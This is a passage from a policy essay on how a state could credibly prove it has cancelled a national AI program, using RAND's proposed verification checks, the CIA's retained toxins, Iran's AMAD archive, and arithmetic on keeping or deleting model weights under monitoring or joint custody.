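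p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If d is 60%, the estimate falls from 30% to about 15%. Two more checks of the same strength, if independent, lower it to about 6% and then 3%. If one bribe or one loyal team could defeat all three checks, the rival should count them as little more than one.

### What a state could offer

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six independent checks: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. All six are meant to detect work that uses thousands of chips for months, so they are much better at detecting a restarted training run than a copy of the weights on one server.

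The table applies their findings to a cancelled program. The ratings for program history and site access are judgements.

| Offer | What it can show | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program history | Whether models, spending and computing fit together | Now, if the records exist | Nobody can recreate missing logs |
| Access to sites | Whether declared machines are off, gone or in civilian use | Now | Undeclared sites |
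| Chip and power records | Whether a large cluster is missing or busy | Basic records now; precise sensors need development | Small clusters fit within the margin of error |
| Interviews | Whether staff accounts agree | Now | A few people can rehearse a lie |
| Whistleblower protection | What insiders know | Soon, with limited preparation | Few people may know of a hidden copy |
| Continued monitoring | Whether large-scale work restarts | Visits and cameras now; checks on what chips compute need development | The host can expel the monitors |

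Inspectors can learn most from a program history by comparing its parts. A cluster that draws 150 megawatts for 145 days uses 522,000 megawatt-hours. If the electricity bills total 700,000, the government has to explain the other 178,000 megawatt-hours, enough for another 49 days at full power. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed runs that nobody recorded. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to doubtful findings by first requesting clarification, then moving to more intrusive checks if the answer is poor.

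Interviews and whistleblowers are useful because a large program needs many people. Baker and colleagues count 287 contributors listed by OpenAI for GPT-4 and 1,254 listed by Google DeepMind for Gemini. They propose letting staff see some of what their employer has declared, since people can't report a false statement they have never read. Staff would also meet inspectors regularly in person, and could report anonymously and receive rewards for reporting. After cancelling a program, a state would have to extend these measures to former staff and contractors, and their secrecy agreements would have to allow reports to inspectors.

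It is uncertain how reliable checks based on staff would be. One person can keep a copy of a model, even if retraining one in secret might involve hundreds. Baker and colleagues doubt that these checks would reliably catch small-scale use, and expect fewer human witnesses as AI takes over more of the work. Harack and colleagues would use them mainly alongside other checks, but note that states could set them up comparatively quickly.

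The technical checks need more time. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the chip, network and sensor methods until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think new monitoring equipment outside the chips might take only months of focused work, while new security features inside them would take years to reach enough data centres. Eventually such features might restrict a model to approved chips by keeping its weights encrypted everywhere else, but they wouldn't restrict copies made before then.

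A government that cancelled its program this year would therefore have to rely mainly on documents, visits and people. Rivals would also spy on it, whatever evidence it offered. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

### The toxins the CIA kept

A government that intends to give up a weapon may still not know what its own staff have kept. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and added toxins (poisons that living things produce) in February 1970. The army destroyed its stocks at Fort Detrick in Maryland. According to one senator, it repeated the procedure several times, much of it in public, to convince Americans and other countries.

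The CIA had its own stock at Fort Detrick. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), the record of Senate hearings on the case, explains how some of it survived. In May 1975 CIA staff found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a small, little-used storeroom. A branch chief had kept the toxin because it was so difficult and expensive to extract that destroying it seemed senseless. When his chief told him to have Fort Detrick destroy the CIA's materials, he passed on the instruction but left out the toxin, which the CIA had already taken back. He and the project officer both said they had told no superior.

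Witnesses disagreed about whether anybody had disobeyed an order. Richard Helms, the former CIA director, recalled clear instructions to destroy the stock. Nathan Gordon, a former branch chief, testified that he knew of no directive telling the CIA to do so. Senator Robert Morgan had a Defense Department memorandum on carrying out Nixon's decision, addressed only to officials in that department.

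Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the project, and they kept few records. The work came to light because a later director, William Colby, kept asking staff to report questionable past activities, and an officer mentioned it. Even then, only 5 of the 11 grams matched the CIA's inventory, and the witnesses couldn't say where the other 6 had come from.

Foreign inspectors could have questioned Nixon's advisers for weeks without learning about the toxin. An engineer might reason about model weights much as the branch chief did about the toxin, since a model that cost $1 billion to train can seem too valuable to delete. A cancellation order should therefore name every agency and contractor that might hold a copy, and require a signed account from each. An amnesty period would also help, because someone who has hidden a copy has little reason to admit it if the penalty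 is prison.

### Iran's AMAD plan and its archive

Iran's case is harder to judge because the government has never admitted having a weapons program. The AMAD plan was a secret project led by the physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort on work relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. Some activities continued afterwards, but the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills.

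The account of how the plan ended relies more on intelligence. In 2011 the IAEA described information that senior officials had ordered a halt in late 2003 and that staff had stayed on to write up their results. US intelligence agencies had judged in 2007, with high confidence, that Iran stopped its weapons work in autumn 2003.

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages of documents and 183 CDs. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had hidden this archive to resume the work later, and that Fakhrizadeh had kept many of the same people together in a new organisation. Iran called the documents fake. Outside specialists who examined some of them thought they were genuine, but that doesn't prove what Iran planned to do with them. After Netanyahu's announcement, the IAEA repeated its finding that it had no credible indications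 of weapons work after 2009.

The agency continued to investigate undeclared sites and found traces of uranium at some of them. In May 2025, more than 20 years after the reported halt, it concluded that three of them had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material.

Iran could have helped prove that its nuclear weapons program was over by giving its archive to inspectors in 2003. Because it kept the files secret, they looked like preparation for a restart. South Africa destroyed its documents, which left gaps that inspectors had to fill. For an AI program, the safest course is probably to give inspectors the computing and purchase records, and to seal the training code so that the government can't open it alone.

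The IAEA now has less access in Iran than it had before 2025. Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States later joined the attacks. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November, in which the agency said it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium. In the previous quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station.

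The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling. Another war began on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further strikes on nuclear facilities. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), Iran says it can't discuss monitoring while it is under threat of attack, but remains committed to resuming its obligations when conditions allow. None of this establishes that Iran has restarted weapons work, and the UN nuclear agency can't tell whether it has.

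A state can have real grounds to fear inspections, even though Iran's stated reason for refusing them is self-serving. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that what they learned would help foreign powers attack his regime. A list of data centres could also help an attacker choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk.

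### The dilemma of retained assets

A state that ends its program may want to keep a copy of the weights in case a rival cheats. The rival will see that copy as a way to restart. Suppose two states both cancel their programs but keep their clusters and staff. Either could retrain its model in about five months, or restart in about half a month if it still had the weights. One state restarts in secret, and the other notices after a month and restarts too. The honest state regains its capability later than the cheat by:

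lag = time to notice + honest state's rebuild time − cheat's rebuild time

| Honest state's weights | Cheat's weights | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Deleted | 1 + 5 − 5 = 1 month |
| Deleted | Kept | 1 + 5 − 0.5 = 5.5 months |
| Kept | Deleted | 1 + 0.5 − 5 = −3.5 months, so the honest state is ready first |
| Kept | Kept | 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 month |

Keeping the weights improves the honest state's position by 4.5 months whether or not the cheat kept its own, so both states have a reason to keep them. If both do, the lag is one month, the same as if both had deleted them, but the cheat is ready two weeks before anyone notices. If both had deleted them, a state that noticed after one month would have four more months to protest, impose sanctions or prepare.

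Deletion doesn't fully solve the problem, because neither state can prove that it deleted every copy. A cautious government might conclude that if it deleted its own copies, it would lose its insurance and still face suspicion.

#### Reciprocal monitoring

If each state let the other monitor its data centres, each would notice sooner if the other restarted its program. Noticing within three days instead of a month would give almost five months of warning if the cheating state no longer had the weights, but only about 12 days if it had kept them. Harack and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors face the same constraint, since they have to visit more often if a state could build a weapon quickly.

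Monitoring works best if states also give up their large clusters or move them to shared sites. A state that secretly kept a copy of a model could still run it on a few chips, but it would need many more to serve a whole army or speed up research on a large scale. Rivals have a reasonable chance of noticing a cluster of that size. Reciprocal monitoring can therefore ease the dilemma over large-scale use, but it does little about a model that is dangerous on a single server.

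#### Joint custody

The states could also store their model weights in a place that neither controls. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together, so they could run sensitive checks without either side seeing the other's data. A similar building could hold encrypted models.

The difficulty is deciding who can take the weights out. If both states have to agree, a cheating state can stop the honest one from retrieving its model, which was its insurance against cheating. If either state can withdraw its own model at will, the arrangement offers little more reassurance than a national vault.

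As a compromise, each state could be allowed to withdraw its weights from the vault after giving public notice of, say, three months. Its rival would then have about three and a half months of warning before a model from the vault was running. An honest state whose rival had secretly kept a copy would be four months behind, compared with 5.5 months if it had deleted its weights. Each extra month of notice would give the rival another month of warning but put an honest state another month behind a cheating one, so the states could bargain over the length.

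Joint custody seems worth trying for a model that both sides consider safe enough to keep, but it covers only the copies they declare. The government hosting the model could also seize the building or, as Iran has done, shut inspectors out, so a third country that neither side could easily pressure would be a better host.
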